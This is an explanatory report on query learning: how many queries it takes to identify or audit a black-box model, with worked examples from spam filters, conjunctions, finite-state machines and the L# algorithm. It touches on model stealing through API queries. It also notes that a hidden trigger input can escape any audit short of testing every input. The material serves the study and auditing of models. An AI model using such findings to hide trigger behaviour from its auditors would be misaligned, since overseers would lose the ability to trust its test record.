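# How many queries it takes to learn what a black-box model will do

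## Black boxes, queries and what it means to know a model

A black-box model is one whose users can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights, code or internal activity. Researchers call this black-box access; white-box access also lets them inspect the internals. Almost everyone who uses a commercial language model (a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives) has only black-box access, as does a bank that buys a fraud detector from another company.

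People with opposite interests want to know how much a user can learn about a model just by asking it questions, and how many questions that takes. A company that sells access to a model worries that customers will copy it, while an auditor worries that a clean test record may mean very little. Computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1980s under the name of query learning. A query is one question put to the model, and the query complexity of a task is, roughly, the number of queries the best method needs.

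### Three kinds of black box

The simplest black box is a fixed function. The same input always gives the same output, the order of the queries makes no difference, and repeating a query reveals nothing new. A spam filter whose output depends only on the current message works this way.

A vending machine does not always respond the same way to the same button, because its response depends on the coins that went in earlier. For a machine with memory, a query is a whole sequence of inputs. If the learner can reset the machine to its starting state between sequences, the machine is a fixed function of the input sequence, but there are infinitely many possible sequences. Without a reset, each query starts in the state where the last one ended, and the learner may never get a second try from the same state.

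The third kind is a source of random text, which can give a different answer each time to the same prompt. The learner is trying to learn a probability distribution. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) defines a language model as a distribution over all strings of a fixed length T built from a fixed alphabet of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). Repeating a query is now useful because each answer is a fresh draw. But no finite number of draws determines a probability exactly, so the learner has to settle for a distribution close to the true one. Liu and Moitra measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

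A commercial chatbot combines random text, replies that depend on the conversation so far, and a way to reset it by opening a new conversation. We can also only assume that the model stays fixed. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whichever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have, and OpenAI updated the model behind it on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. A learner who sent queries both before and after one of those dates would have been studying two models and mistaking them for one.

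### Kinds of access

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), in which the learner tries to identify an unknown set, such as the messages that a filter blocks. Five kinds of access matter in the rest of this report.

- Random examples: inputs arrive from some probability distribution, each with the model's output attached. The learner has no say in which inputs come.
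- Membership queries: the learner picks one input and receives the model's output on it. Where the output is more than yes or no, the usual name is an output query.
- Equivalence queries: the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and receives either "correct" or a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. Angluin puts no condition on which counterexample comes back, so a method has to work even with the least helpful one.
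- Queries that return probabilities: the learner sees how likely the model was to give various outputs, as well as the output it gave.
- Queries that continue a given prefix: the learner supplies the first t tokens of a string and receives a random continuation, drawn from the model's own distribution given that beginning. Liu and Moitra call this a conditional query.

Anyone with an account can make membership queries to a commercial model by sending a prompt and reading the reply. The reply is a random draw, though, and customers often cannot reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature setting. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and Anthropic, in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, tells developers to omit the setting. Random examples are no harder to get, because the learner can draw inputs at random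 from their own collection and submit them.

To answer an equivalence query, the vendor would have to compare the customer's hypothesis with the model on every possible input, and no vendor offers that. Random testing can stand in for it, and a later section works out how many queries that takes.

Access to probabilities has been shrinking. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's Gemini models would show probability scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt asked why newer models returned none and was told that the 3.X models no longer provide them and that this was intended. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for probabilities unless they turn the model's reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna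 allow this, but GPT-6 Astra does not, so it provides no probabilities. Anthropic accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the probability field as "always empty".

A learner can get around this by repeating the same query. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use a model's probability of answering "yes" to various questions. Where an interface hides that probability, they estimate it by averaging repeated samples. The average of k samples has a standard error of at most 0.5/√k, so 400 samples usually give the probability to within about 0.05. If the interface returned the probability, one query would give it exactly.

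Some vendors still accept prefix queries, in which a developer writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues from there. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation of a tool that connects to many vendors' models, lists DeepSeek and Mistral as accepting them. Anthropic calls this prefill, but Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error to anyone who tries it. Someone studying that model can do little more than choose a conversation and receive one random reply to it each time.

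### Five goals and one spam filter

"Knowing" a model can mean at least five things, and a budget that is ample for one can be hopeless for another. Take a spam filter that reads ten yes/no features of a message: whether the sender is in the address book, whether there is a link, an attachment, a mention of money, and so on. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of features. Suppose the learner knows that the filter blocks exactly one combination, but not which one, and can afford 100 queries. (This is Angluin's example of one-element sets, dressed up as a filter.)

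Exact identification means finding a hypothesis that agrees with the model on every input. If the first 100 combinations all pass, 924 of the 1,024 candidate filters remain, and in the worst case the learner needs 1,023 queries. Equivalence queries do not help if each proposal has to be one of the candidates, because the reply to a proposal that the filter blocks combination x can be that x passes, which eliminates only one candidate.

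PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", requires less. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Suppose both are 0.05 and the distribution is the user's real mail. The learner collects 59 random messages with the filter's verdicts. If the filter blocked one of them, the learner has found the combination. If it blocked none, the learner concludes that the filter blocks nothing. This is wrong about only one combination, and it breaks the 5% limit only if that combination makes up more than 5% of the mail. The chance that 59 random messages all miss a combination that common is less than 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So 59 examples are enough, and would be even if the filter read fifty features.

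Predicting the output on one given input takes a single query if the learner can submit that input. Sometimes the learner can't, for instance because the input is a situation nobody wants to bring about. The learner then has to infer the output from results on other inputs, and with this filter may have to test all 1,023 of them to be certain.

The number of queries needed to certify a property depends on the property. To certify that the filter never blocks anyone in the address book, the learner must check 512 combinations of features, and if the filter passes the first 100, 412 remain unchecked. A narrower guarantee takes fewer queries. If it covers only messages from the address book with no link, no attachment and no mention of money, four features are fixed and six are free, so 64 queries are enough.

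The last goal is to estimate how often something happens, here the share of incoming mail that the filter blocks. A hundred random messages are enough to estimate that share with a standard error of at most five percentage points, but the learner finds out little about which messages will be blocked. If the blocked combination appears in one message in a thousand, a sample of 100 will miss it about nine times out of ten, and the learner will report a rate of zero. That is a very good estimate of the rate, but it is worthless as evidence that the filter never blocks anything. The same is true of the PAC learner's "blocks nothing", even though it met the PAC standard.

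### The worst case over a candidate class

The figure of 1,023 is a worst case, and it depends on what the learner knew at the start. The candidate class is the set of models that the learner considers possible before the first query. Write C for the class and q(A, f) for the number of queries that a method A makes before it succeeds on model f. The query complexity of C is then

$$\min_A \max_{f \in C} q(A, f),$$

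the score of the best method on the candidate that suits it least. Theorists usually find such numbers by imagining an adversary who has not yet settled on a model. The adversary gives the least informative answer to each query, subject to one rule: at least one candidate must fit all the answers so far. Against the spam filter the adversary says "not blocked" every time and loses one suspect per query, which is where 1,023 comes from.

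The number of membership queries needed to identify a model exactly depends on the class of candidate models. For a filter that blocks only messages with all ten features, the learner needs no queries if that filter is the only candidate. If there is one other candidate, the learner needs one query, on an input where the two differ. If the candidates are the 1,024 filters that each block a single combination of features, the learner may need as many as 1,023 queries, and if any filter at all is possible, it needs 1,024.

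A statement of how many queries are needed also has to specify the kind of access. Angluin also considers superset queries, in which the learner proposes a set and asks whether it contains every member of the unknown set. If it does not, the reply includes a member that the proposal left out. A single superset query that proposes the empty set reveals the blocked combination.

Real filters are not chosen by an adversary, but dropping that worst-case assumption helps little here. If all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, exact identification still takes about 512 queries on average. The gap between the average and worst case can be much larger in other classes, so it is worth checking which one a bound describes.

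### Queries are not computation

Query complexity counts the queries a learner makes but not the computation needed to choose them, and a learner can need few queries but a lot of computation. Angluin describes a majority-vote strategy for equivalence queries, in which the learner may propose any hypothesis, including one outside the candidate class. The learner lists every candidate that fits the answers so far and proposes the hypothesis that gives, on each input, the output most of them give. If the proposal is wrong, the counterexample is an input on which at least half of the listed candidates were also wrong, and the learner removes them. With N candidates, the learner needs at most log₂ N queries.

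A neural network with a known layout and a billion 16-bit weights is one of at most 2^16,000,000,000 possible networks, so this method would identify its function exactly with 16 billion equivalence queries. That is a lot of queries, but the computation is far more impractical, because the learner would have to poll up to 2^16,000,000,000 networks to work out a single proposal.

Tamon (2014), in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*, describes how much extra computing power would close the gap for Boolean circuits, which are networks of and, or and not gates. A vote among a modest number of randomly chosen surviving candidates can replace the full vote. Choosing them fairly is hard, but it becomes feasible with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a problem has a solution, provided that any proposed solution is quick to check. With the oracle, a learner can identify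 circuits using a number of equivalence queries and an amount of computing time that both grow only polynomially (as a fixed power of the circuit's size). Without it, the number of queries would still be manageable, but Tamon reports strong cryptographic evidence that no polynomial-time method exists.

Better access to a model can also reduce the computation needed to learn it. Hidden Markov models are simple text generators that move at random between a few unseen states and emit a token at each step. Researchers believe that learning them from random samples alone is computationally hard in general, and Liu and Moitra avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose prefixes.

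### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose now that the learner knows only that the model is a fixed function from n yes/no features to a yes/no output, so every such function is a candidate. If the learner stops with one input x untested, at least two candidates still fit all the answers received. They differ only in their output on x, so the learner can't tell which one is the model. Exact identification therefore takes all 2^n membership queries, whatever order the learner asks them in.

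Even after a learner has tested half the inputs, every pattern of answers on the other half is still possible. If all functions were equally likely to begin with, the learner's guess on any untested input would be no better than a coin toss.

With n = 20 binary features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A learner making ten queries a second can try them all in about 29 hours, so a small enough black box can be known completely. With 40 features, trying every input at the same rate would take around 3,500 years.

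A language model has far more possible prompts than the 20-feature filter has inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (a round number for illustration), there are 10^10 prompts of two tokens, nearly ten thousand times the filter's number of inputs. There are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens, and a billion queries a second for a billion years would cover about 3 × 10^25 of them. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's maximum input as 922,000 tokens. Even with a vocabulary of only two tokens, the number of prompts of that length would have more than 277,000 digits.

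The learner therefore has to rule out nearly all functions before making any queries, using knowledge from elsewhere, such as how people build and train these systems. Developers face the same difficulty with training data. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can match a model's training data and still differ elsewhere. Which of them the model computes depends on the biases introduced by its architecture and training method. If researchers understood those biases well, they could specify a much smaller class of candidate functions. At present they mostly have to assume one, and any query count they derive holds only if the real model belongs to it.

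## Why the set of candidate models decides how many queries are needed

A learner has to rule out most functions in advance, but the number of candidates remaining is a poor guide to the number of queries needed. For one class of about a million candidates, a learner can always find the right model with 20 membership queries, while for another class of about the same size it may need more than a million. The difference comes from where the candidates in each class disagree with one another, and much of the theory since Angluin's 1988 paper has been an attempt to measure that.

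### The information bound

The size of the class does set a minimum. Suppose each answer is yes or no, and draw the learner's method as a tree. The first query sits at the root, each answer leads down a branch to the next query, and every path ends at a leaf where the learner names a model. If two candidates led to the same leaf, the learner would name the same model for both and be wrong about at least one. So a tree that works for every candidate in the class C has at least |C| leaves. A binary tree of depth q has at most 2^q leaves, which means that the worst-case number of queries q satisfies

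$$q \ge \log_2 |C|.$$

For a class of 2^20 = 1,048,576 candidates and queries with two possible answers, this information bound is 20 queries. If all the candidates are equally likely, the average can't fall below 20 either, because no binary tree with that many leaves has a smaller average depth. The bound is lower when answers can take more values. If the model returns a score with 1,024 possible values, two queries could in principle separate all the candidates, because 1,024^2 = 1,048,576.

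### Twenty queries for a million candidates

Suppose a model reads 20 yes/no features and answers yes exactly when all the features on some unknown list are present. This kind of rule is called a monotone conjunction. There are 2^20 possible lists, including the empty list, which makes the model always answer yes.

The learner submits an input with every feature switched on except one. A no means the missing feature is on the list, and a yes means it isn't. Doing this once for each feature takes 20 queries, and by the information bound no method does better. Each query splits the surviving candidates exactly in half, whatever the earlier answers were.

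### A million queries for a million candidates

Now suppose the model answers yes on at most one of the 2^20 inputs. This single-exception class has 2^20 + 1 members, one for each input plus one that always answers no, so the information bound is 21 queries. The class extends the earlier spam filter example with more features and the possibility that the filter blocks nothing.

The adversary from the spam-filter example can force the learner to test every input:

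1. The adversary keeps a list of the candidates that fit all the answers so far. At the start it has 1,048,577 entries.
2. Whatever input x the learner submits, the adversary answers no. This removes one entry, the model that answers yes only on x.
3. After k different queries, "never" is still on the list, along with one candidate for each of the 1,048,576 − k untested inputs.
4. If the learner stops while some input z is untested and concludes "never", the adversary reveals that the model answers yes on z. If the learner concludes "only on z", the adversary reveals "never".

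The learner is guaranteed to know what the model will do only after all 1,048,576 queries. Even if the exception is equally likely to be at any input, 10,000 different queries have less than a 1% chance of finding it.

One query can refute the claim that a model never shows some behaviour, if the learner happens to pick the right input. An auditor looking for a trigger (an input on which the model shows a behaviour it does not show elsewhere) can therefore stop as soon as they find one. Confirming that there is no trigger requires querying every input, unless the candidate class and the answers so far rule out a trigger among the untested inputs.

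Classes that look harmless can also contain models with a single exception. Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant whose credit score reaches an unknown cut-off, and there are 2^20 possible cut-offs. The learner can find the cut-off in 20 queries by testing the middle score, discarding half the range and repeating. Now suppose the model instead draws a straight line through a plane of two numbers and approves everyone on one side. *Active classification with comparison queries* notes that, in the worst case, choosing which points to query is then no better than receiving labels passively. If the applicants lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from all the rest, so the learner may have to query every applicant to find the exception. A machine with memory can also have an exception that appears only after a particular long input sequence, like a combination lock.

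PAC learning avoids the problem because it lets the learner answer "never" and be wrong about one rare input. This no longer works if errors in one direction are forbidden. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) return to the learning model Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, which differs from the PAC model that grew out of it. Valiant's learner sees only random examples with the answer yes and can make membership queries. Its final rule may miss a small fraction of the yes inputs but must never answer yes where the black-box model answers no.

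Suppose "yes" means "safe", and one candidate model answers "yes" to every input, while each of the others answers "yes" to all but one. The VC dimension, the standard measure of how many random examples PAC learning takes, is 1 for this class, so PAC learning is easy. But Hanneke and colleagues prove that no learner can meet Valiant's standard on this class using a number of examples and queries polynomial in the number of features. If all safe inputs are equally common, a rule that accepts most of them must accept a great many unchecked inputs, and the unsafe one may be among them.

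### Teaching sets

One way to measure how candidates disagree is to ask how many examples it would take to prove which model it is to someone who knows only the candidate class. A teaching set for a model is a set of inputs, with the model's outputs on them, that no other candidate fits. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class as the size of the smallest teaching set for the candidate that is hardest to teach:

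$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{f \in C}\ \min\{|T| : T \text{ is a teaching set for } f \text{ in } C\}.$$

The examples must convince any learner who sticks to candidates that fit them, so the teacher can't use a prearranged code.

Goldman and Kearns show that the smallest teaching set for a conjunction that lists r of the n features has r + 1 examples, or n if it lists all of them. One example with only the listed features switched on gets a yes, which proves that no other feature is on the list. Then r examples, each with just one listed feature switched off, get a no, which proves that every listed feature is required. With 20 features in total, a three-feature rule takes 4 examples to teach, though a learner who doesn't know the list may need 20 queries to find it. The hardest lists take 20 examples to teach, so the teaching dimension is 20.

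In the single-exception class, one example is enough to teach any model that answers yes on some input. Teaching "Never" requires all 1,048,576 examples, and this is the teaching dimension of the class because no other model in it requires more.

The membership queries that identify a model, together with their answers, form a teaching set for it, so the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of queries needed. This bound can be far below the number needed. Removing "never" from the single-exception class, so that the model answers yes on exactly one input, lowers the teaching dimension from 1,048,576 to 1. The learner still needs 1,048,575 queries in the worst case, for the same reason that the spam filter took 1,023.

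The same gap appears with boxes. Suppose a model reads three numbers from 0 to 99 and answers yes when each falls within its own unknown range. Goldman and Kearns show that a box in d dimensions can be taught with 2 + 2d examples, or 8 here, using two opposite corners and a point just outside each face. But if the box is a single cell out of a million, someone who doesn't know where it is may have to query nearly every cell to find it, while someone who does can prove its location with at most 8 examples.

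### The extended teaching dimension

The teaching dimension fails here because it considers only candidate functions, and the adversary's answers need not match any candidate. Answering "no" to every query, for example, describes a function outside the exactly-one-input class. *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) fixes this by including such functions. For any function b from inputs to yes or no, whether or not it is a candidate, a specifying set is a set of inputs such that at most one candidate agrees with b on all of them. Each b has a smallest specifying set, and the extended teaching dimension (XTD) is the size of the largest of these.

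Write MQ(C) for the worst-case number of membership queries. Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, give a proof that yields

$$\mathrm{XTD}(C) \le \mathrm{MQ}(C) \le \mathrm{XTD}(C)\cdot\lceil \ln |C| \rceil.$$

The lower bound follows from answering a learner's queries according to the worst b. The learner can stop only when at most one candidate fits the answers. The inputs queried by then form a specifying set for b, so there must be at least XTD of them.

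The upper bound comes from a method for choosing queries. Let b be the function that gives, on each input, the output that most surviving candidates give, and let d be the extended teaching dimension, assumed to be at least 2. For some set of at most d inputs, at most one survivor agrees with b on the whole set. Every other survivor disagrees with b on at least one of these inputs, so there is an input in the set on which at least 1/d of them disagree with b. The learner submits that input. An answer that matches b removes the candidates that disagreed, and any other answer removes at least half of the survivors. Each query therefore leaves at most about 1 − 1/d of the candidates, and after about d ln |C| queries one is left.

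For conjunctions, the extended teaching dimension is 20. The 20 inputs with one feature switched off are a specifying set for any b, because every pattern of answers to them fits exactly one list. No smaller number is enough, because the ordinary teaching dimension is also 20. For the single-exception class, a b that answers "no" to everything again requires all 1,048,576 inputs. For cut-offs on a line, the extended teaching dimension is only 2, as lecture notes from the University of Washington show, because two neighbouring scores with different answers either identify the cut-off or rule out every candidate.

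| Candidate class | Information bound | Teaching dimension | Extended teaching dimension | Worst-case membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of 20 features | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2^20 possible cut-offs | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Yes on exactly one of 2^20 inputs | 20 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| Yes on one of 2^20 inputs or none | 21 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

In all four classes, the number of queries needed equals the information bound or the extended teaching dimension, whichever is larger. This is not guaranteed for other classes. The upper bound can be well above the number needed, and it gives 280 queries for conjunctions and 28 for cut-offs.

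Balcázar and colleagues credit Hellerstein and co-authors with showing that the ordinary teaching dimension determines whether polynomially many membership queries suffice, provided the class is closed under fixing features. This means that holding some features constant in any candidate must produce a model that is also a candidate. The exactly-one-input class does not meet this condition, because fixing a feature at the wrong value produces "never", which is not in the class.

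### Equivalence queries and the halving algorithm

Learning the single-exception class takes many membership queries because the learner has to find the exception on its own. With equivalence queries, whoever supplies the counterexample finds it for the learner.

Angluin's majority-vote strategy, also called the halving algorithm, never needs more than about log₂ |C| equivalence queries, and here it needs only one. Nearly all the candidates answer no on every input, so the majority proposal is "never", and the reply is either "correct" or the exception. If "never" is not a candidate and the learner may propose only candidates, the number of queries rises to 1,048,575. For such a learner, adding "never" to the class raises the number of membership queries by one but cuts the number of equivalence queries from 1,048,575 to one. This helps an auditor only if someone can answer the equivalence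 query.

For some classes, the learner can find the majority proposal without checking every candidate. With conjunctions, it is always the conjunction of all the features not yet ruled out. The learner starts by proposing all 20 features. Any counterexample is an input where the model answers yes even though some of the proposed features are off, so the learner removes those features from the proposal. The learner needs at most 20 counterexamples to identify the model, and only has to store one list.

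Angluin extends the trick to rules that combine many clauses, each requiring at least one of up to k conditions. A condition is the presence or absence of a feature. With n features, there are at most (2n + 1)^k such clauses, and every counterexample eliminates at least one. For 20 features and k = 2, learning the rule takes no more than 1,681 equivalence queries, even though the number of possible rules is enormous.

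For other classes nobody knows a shortcut, and Tamon's account of Boolean circuits already gave cryptographic reasons to think that some have none. In *How many queries are needed to learn?* (1996), Hellerstein and colleagues consider learners who use both kinds of query and propose only candidates. They show that, under a mild technical condition, if polynomially many queries are enough, a sufficiently powerful oracle makes the computation polynomial too. If P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), an ordinary computer could do that oracle's work. Proving that such a class needs few queries but infeasible computation would therefore be very hard, because it would also prove that P and NP differ and so settle the most famous open question in the field.

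A learner can also combine the two kinds of query. Suppose the model outputs yes when any one of several unknown conjunctions holds. Angluin's learner first proposes that the model never outputs yes, and receives an input on which it does. The learner then switches off that input's features one at a time, leaving each one off if the output stays yes. The features still on form one of the conjunctions, which the learner adds to its proposal before making another equivalence query. For m conjunctions over n features, this takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries, so five conjunctions over 20 features take at most 6 equivalence queries and 100 membership queries.

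The method depends on getting counterexamples, as another of Angluin's constructions shows. This construction divides the 20 features into ten pairs and makes a secret selection of one feature from each pair. The model answers yes whenever both features in any pair are on, or when all the features in the secret selection are on. There are 1,024 possible selections. If the learner is told only that a proposal is wrong, without a counterexample, it may need 1,023 queries to find the secret one, because each query rules out at most one selection, as in the single-exception problem.

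### Asking in rounds

A learner who can send thousands of queries at once may care less about the total number of queries than about how often they have to wait for answers. A round is a batch of queries that the learner chooses before seeing any of the batch's answers.

The 20 queries for a conjunction fit in one round, since none depends on another's answer. Cut-offs are different. In a single round the learner has to test every score, because two neighbouring cut-offs differ on only one. If instead each round divides the remaining range into equal parts, the numbers for 2^20 cut-offs are:

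| Rounds | Queries in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 31 | 124 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from the second round. Other classes need many more rounds. *Cryptographic Limitations on Parallelizing Membership and Equivalence Queries with Applications to Random-Self-Reductions* (Fischlin, 2001) reports a result by Bshouty and Cleve on the class just described, in which the model answers yes when any one of several conjunctions holds. A learner limited to polynomially many membership and equivalence queries needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as n/log n, where n is the number of features, even with unlimited computing power.

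Fischlin's own theorem is that, for any polynomial d(n), there is a class that a learner can identify exactly and efficiently in d(n) + 1 rounds of membership queries, but with only d(n) rounds, no efficient learner can predict the model's output on a random input noticeably better than by tossing a coin, even if it can also make equivalence queries. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as does most of cryptography.

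Fischlin built the class so that a particular sequence of queries leads to a key that identifies the model. A learner who stops one round early doesn't have the key, so the remaining outputs look random. An efficient learner can't make up for the missing round by sending more queries in each round.

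## Learning a finite-state machine from queries

A learner can always identify a fixed function of 20 binary features by trying all 2^20 inputs, but it can't try every query on a machine with memory, because each query is a sequence of inputs and there are infinitely many sequences. For example, a button that has had no effect a thousand times in a row may still have one on the next press.

Learning is possible only because the memory is limited. A finite-state machine has finitely many internal states, and its next state and output depend only on its current state and input. Its whole behaviour fits in a table with one entry for each pair of state and input. With 100 states, 10 inputs and two possible outputs, the table has 1,000 entries, each holding one of 200 combinations of next state and output, so about 7,600 bits describe the machine completely. The difficulty is that the learner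 sees only outputs and never the state. (A DFA is the version that only accepts or rejects strings, and most results carry over from one to the other.)

### Telling states apart from outside

A history is a sequence of inputs given to the machine from its starting state. Two histories u and v lead to states that an outside observer cannot tell apart if every continuation w produces the same outputs after u as after v. A separating sequence for two states is a continuation that produces different outputs from them. States with no separating sequence can be merged without changing the machine's outputs, so n will mean the number of states left after all such mergers. Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, notes that learning algorithms typically rely on this match between states and classes of indistinguishable histories.

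One separating sequence is enough to prove that two histories lead to different states, but no finite number of matching continuations can prove that they lead to the same state unless the learner knows a limit on the number of states. Even a known limit doesn't help much by itself, because there can be too many sequences to test. If two machines with at most 100 states each behave differently, they differ on some sequence of at most 199 inputs, but with 10 inputs to choose from there are 10^199 sequences of that length. Practical algorithms therefore look for separating sequences and treat histories they haven't separated as leading to the same state until a counterexample shows otherwise.

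### Learning a coffee machine

Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, illustrate one such algorithm on a coffee machine with two inputs, a coin and a button, and three states, representing a credit of zero, one or two coins.

| Credit | Insert a coin | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no output, credit becomes 1 | no output, credit stays 0 |
| 1 | no output, credit becomes 2 | no output, credit becomes 0 |
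| 2 | coin returned, credit stays 2 | coffee, credit becomes 1 |

Pressing the button too early loses a coin, but a second coffee costs only one more coin. At the start, the learner knows only the two inputs.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, an algorithm that stores every answer in an observation tree. The root is the starting state, each branch is an input together with the output it produced, and each node is a history the learner has tried. Two nodes are apart if the learner has already seen the same further inputs produce different outputs from them.

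The basis is a set of nodes that are all apart from one another, so each is certainly a different state of the machine. At first it contains only the root. The frontier consists of the nodes one input beyond the basis. L# applies four rules until the teacher, meaning whoever answers the equivalence queries, accepts a proposal:

- Promotion: if a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it is a new state, and the learner moves it into the basis.
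- Extension: if the learner has not yet tried some input from a basis node, they try it.
- Identification: if a frontier node could still be the same state as either of two basis nodes, the learner takes a sequence that separates those two and queries it from the frontier node. The result must differ from what at least one of the two produced, which rules that one out.
- Equivalence: once every frontier node matches exactly one basis node, the learner merges each matching pair. The result is a complete machine, which the learner submits as an equivalence query.

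On the coffee machine, the run goes like this:

1. By extension, the learner queries one coin and then, after a reset, one press of the button. Neither produces any output.
2. The basis has only one node, so both frontier nodes match it. The learner proposes a one-state machine that never outputs anything, and the teacher returns the counterexample "coin, coin, button", which produces coffee.
3. The node after two coins is now apart from the root, because the button gives coffee at one and nothing at the other. But that node lies beyond the frontier, where the promotion rule can't reach it. The learner queries "coin, button" and gets no output. This puts the one-coin node apart from the root, since "coin, button" ends in coffee from the one-coin node and in nothing from the root.
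4. The learner promotes the one-coin node. The two-coin node is then on the frontier and apart from both basis nodes, so the learner promotes it too.
5. By extension, the learner tries a third coin, and the machine returns it.
6. Four frontier nodes remain. The sequence "coin, button" gives different outputs from all three basis nodes, so one query identifies each frontier node. The histories "button" and "coin, button" match the root, "coin, coin, button" matches the one-coin node, and three coins match the two-coin node.
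7. The learner proposes the resulting three-state machine, and the teacher answers "correct".

This took eight output queries, containing 24 inputs between them, and two equivalence queries, one of which failed.

The counterexample in step 2 was as short as possible, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose the teacher instead returned fourteen presses of the button followed by "coin, coin, button". L# finds the part that matters by binary search, a method from Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire. If the one-state hypothesis were right, the first eight presses would lead back to the start, so the learner cuts them and queries the rest. Coffee still comes out, so the hypothesis is wrong about something in the part that remains. The second cut leaves two presses before the coins, and the third leaves none. Coffee comes out both times. The fourth cut removes the first coin, and this time no coffee comes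 out. That coin can't have led back to the start, so the one-coin node is a new state.

Four queries were enough for a counterexample of 17 inputs, and a counterexample of length m takes about log₂ m queries. With a larger hypothesis, the learner replaces the first part with the basis history for the state it should lead to, instead of just deleting it. If the telltale output disappears after a cut, the search continues in the part the learner removed.

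### The same information in a table

L# is recent, but most of its ideas go back to L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* keeps its answers in a table. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) call the row labels access words and the column labels test words, and each cell holds the machine's last output when the learner sends the row's sequence followed by the column's. For the coffee machine, a finished table looks like this:

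| History | coin | button | coin, button |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | none | none |
| coin | none | none | coffee |
| coin, coin | coin | coffee | coffee |
| button | none | none | none |
| coin, button | none | none | none |
| coin, coin, coin | coin | coffee | coffee |
| coin, coin, button | none | none | coffee |

The first three rows are the top half and correspond to the basis of L#. The other four are the bottom half and correspond to the frontier. Before proposing a machine, the learner checks that the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every row in the bottom half is identical to some row in the top half. A row that matches none of them represents a new state and moves to the top half. The table is consistent if any two identical rows in the top half stay identical after any one further input. If they don't, the learner adds a column that separates them.

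L* fills in every cell, even those it doesn't need. In the row for three coins, the first cell is enough to identify the state, because only one state returns a coin, but L* fills in the other two as well. L* also handles a counterexample by adding all its beginnings as new rows, so the work grows in proportion to the counterexample's length, m, instead of log m. For a counterexample of 1,000 inputs, L* adds hundreds of new rows when about ten queries would be enough.

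### An upper bound

Let k be the number of inputs, n the number of states and m the length of the longest counterexample. Vaandrager and colleagues prove that L# learns any such machine with

$$O(kn^2 + n\log m)$$

output queries and at most n − 1 failed equivalence queries, which equals the best bound known for any algorithm.

Each part of the formula bounds the number of queries needed for one task. The machine has kn transitions, and each could lead to any of n states. An identification query rules out at least one of those states, so finding where a transition leads takes at most about n queries, or kn² for all the transitions. Every counterexample adds at least one state to the basis, which can't have more states than the machine, so there are at most n − 1 counterexamples, and each takes about log₂ m queries to process.

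For k = 10, n = 100 and m = 1,000, kn² is 100,000 and n log₂ m is about 1,000, which makes 101,000. This figure is not yet a limit on anything. The O means "at most some constant times", and the formula doesn't include the constant, which could be 1 or 50. For L#, the proof contains enough detail to work it out. Vaandrager and colleagues define a score for the observation tree that rises by at least one whenever the learner applies a rule, and show that it never exceeds

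$$\tfrac{1}{2}n(n+1) + kn + (n-1)(kn+1),$$

which is 105,149 here. Extension and identification make one query per application. Processing 99 counterexamples at ten queries each adds 990, so L# never needs more than about 106,000 output queries for a machine of this size.

### A lower bound

Could a cleverer algorithm get by with a few thousand? In the worst case it can't, unless it makes many more equivalence queries. Kruger and colleagues prove that for every learning algorithm, with n at least 3 and k at least 2,

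$$\text{outputs} + \left(\lceil \tfrac n2\rceil - 1\right)\cdot\text{equivalences} \;\ge\; (k-1)\,\lfloor \tfrac n2\rfloor\left(\lceil \tfrac n2\rceil - 1\right),$$

counting only equivalence queries that fail.

The proof builds a family of machines whose transitions are hard to discover. With n = 100 states and k = 10 inputs, the states are arranged in a line, and one input, a, moves the machine one step along it. From each of the first 50 states, each of the other nine inputs moves the machine to some state in the second half of the line. The learner has to identify all 450 of these jumps, each of which has 50 possible destinations. Every output is 0, except that input b gives a 1 in the second-to-last state.

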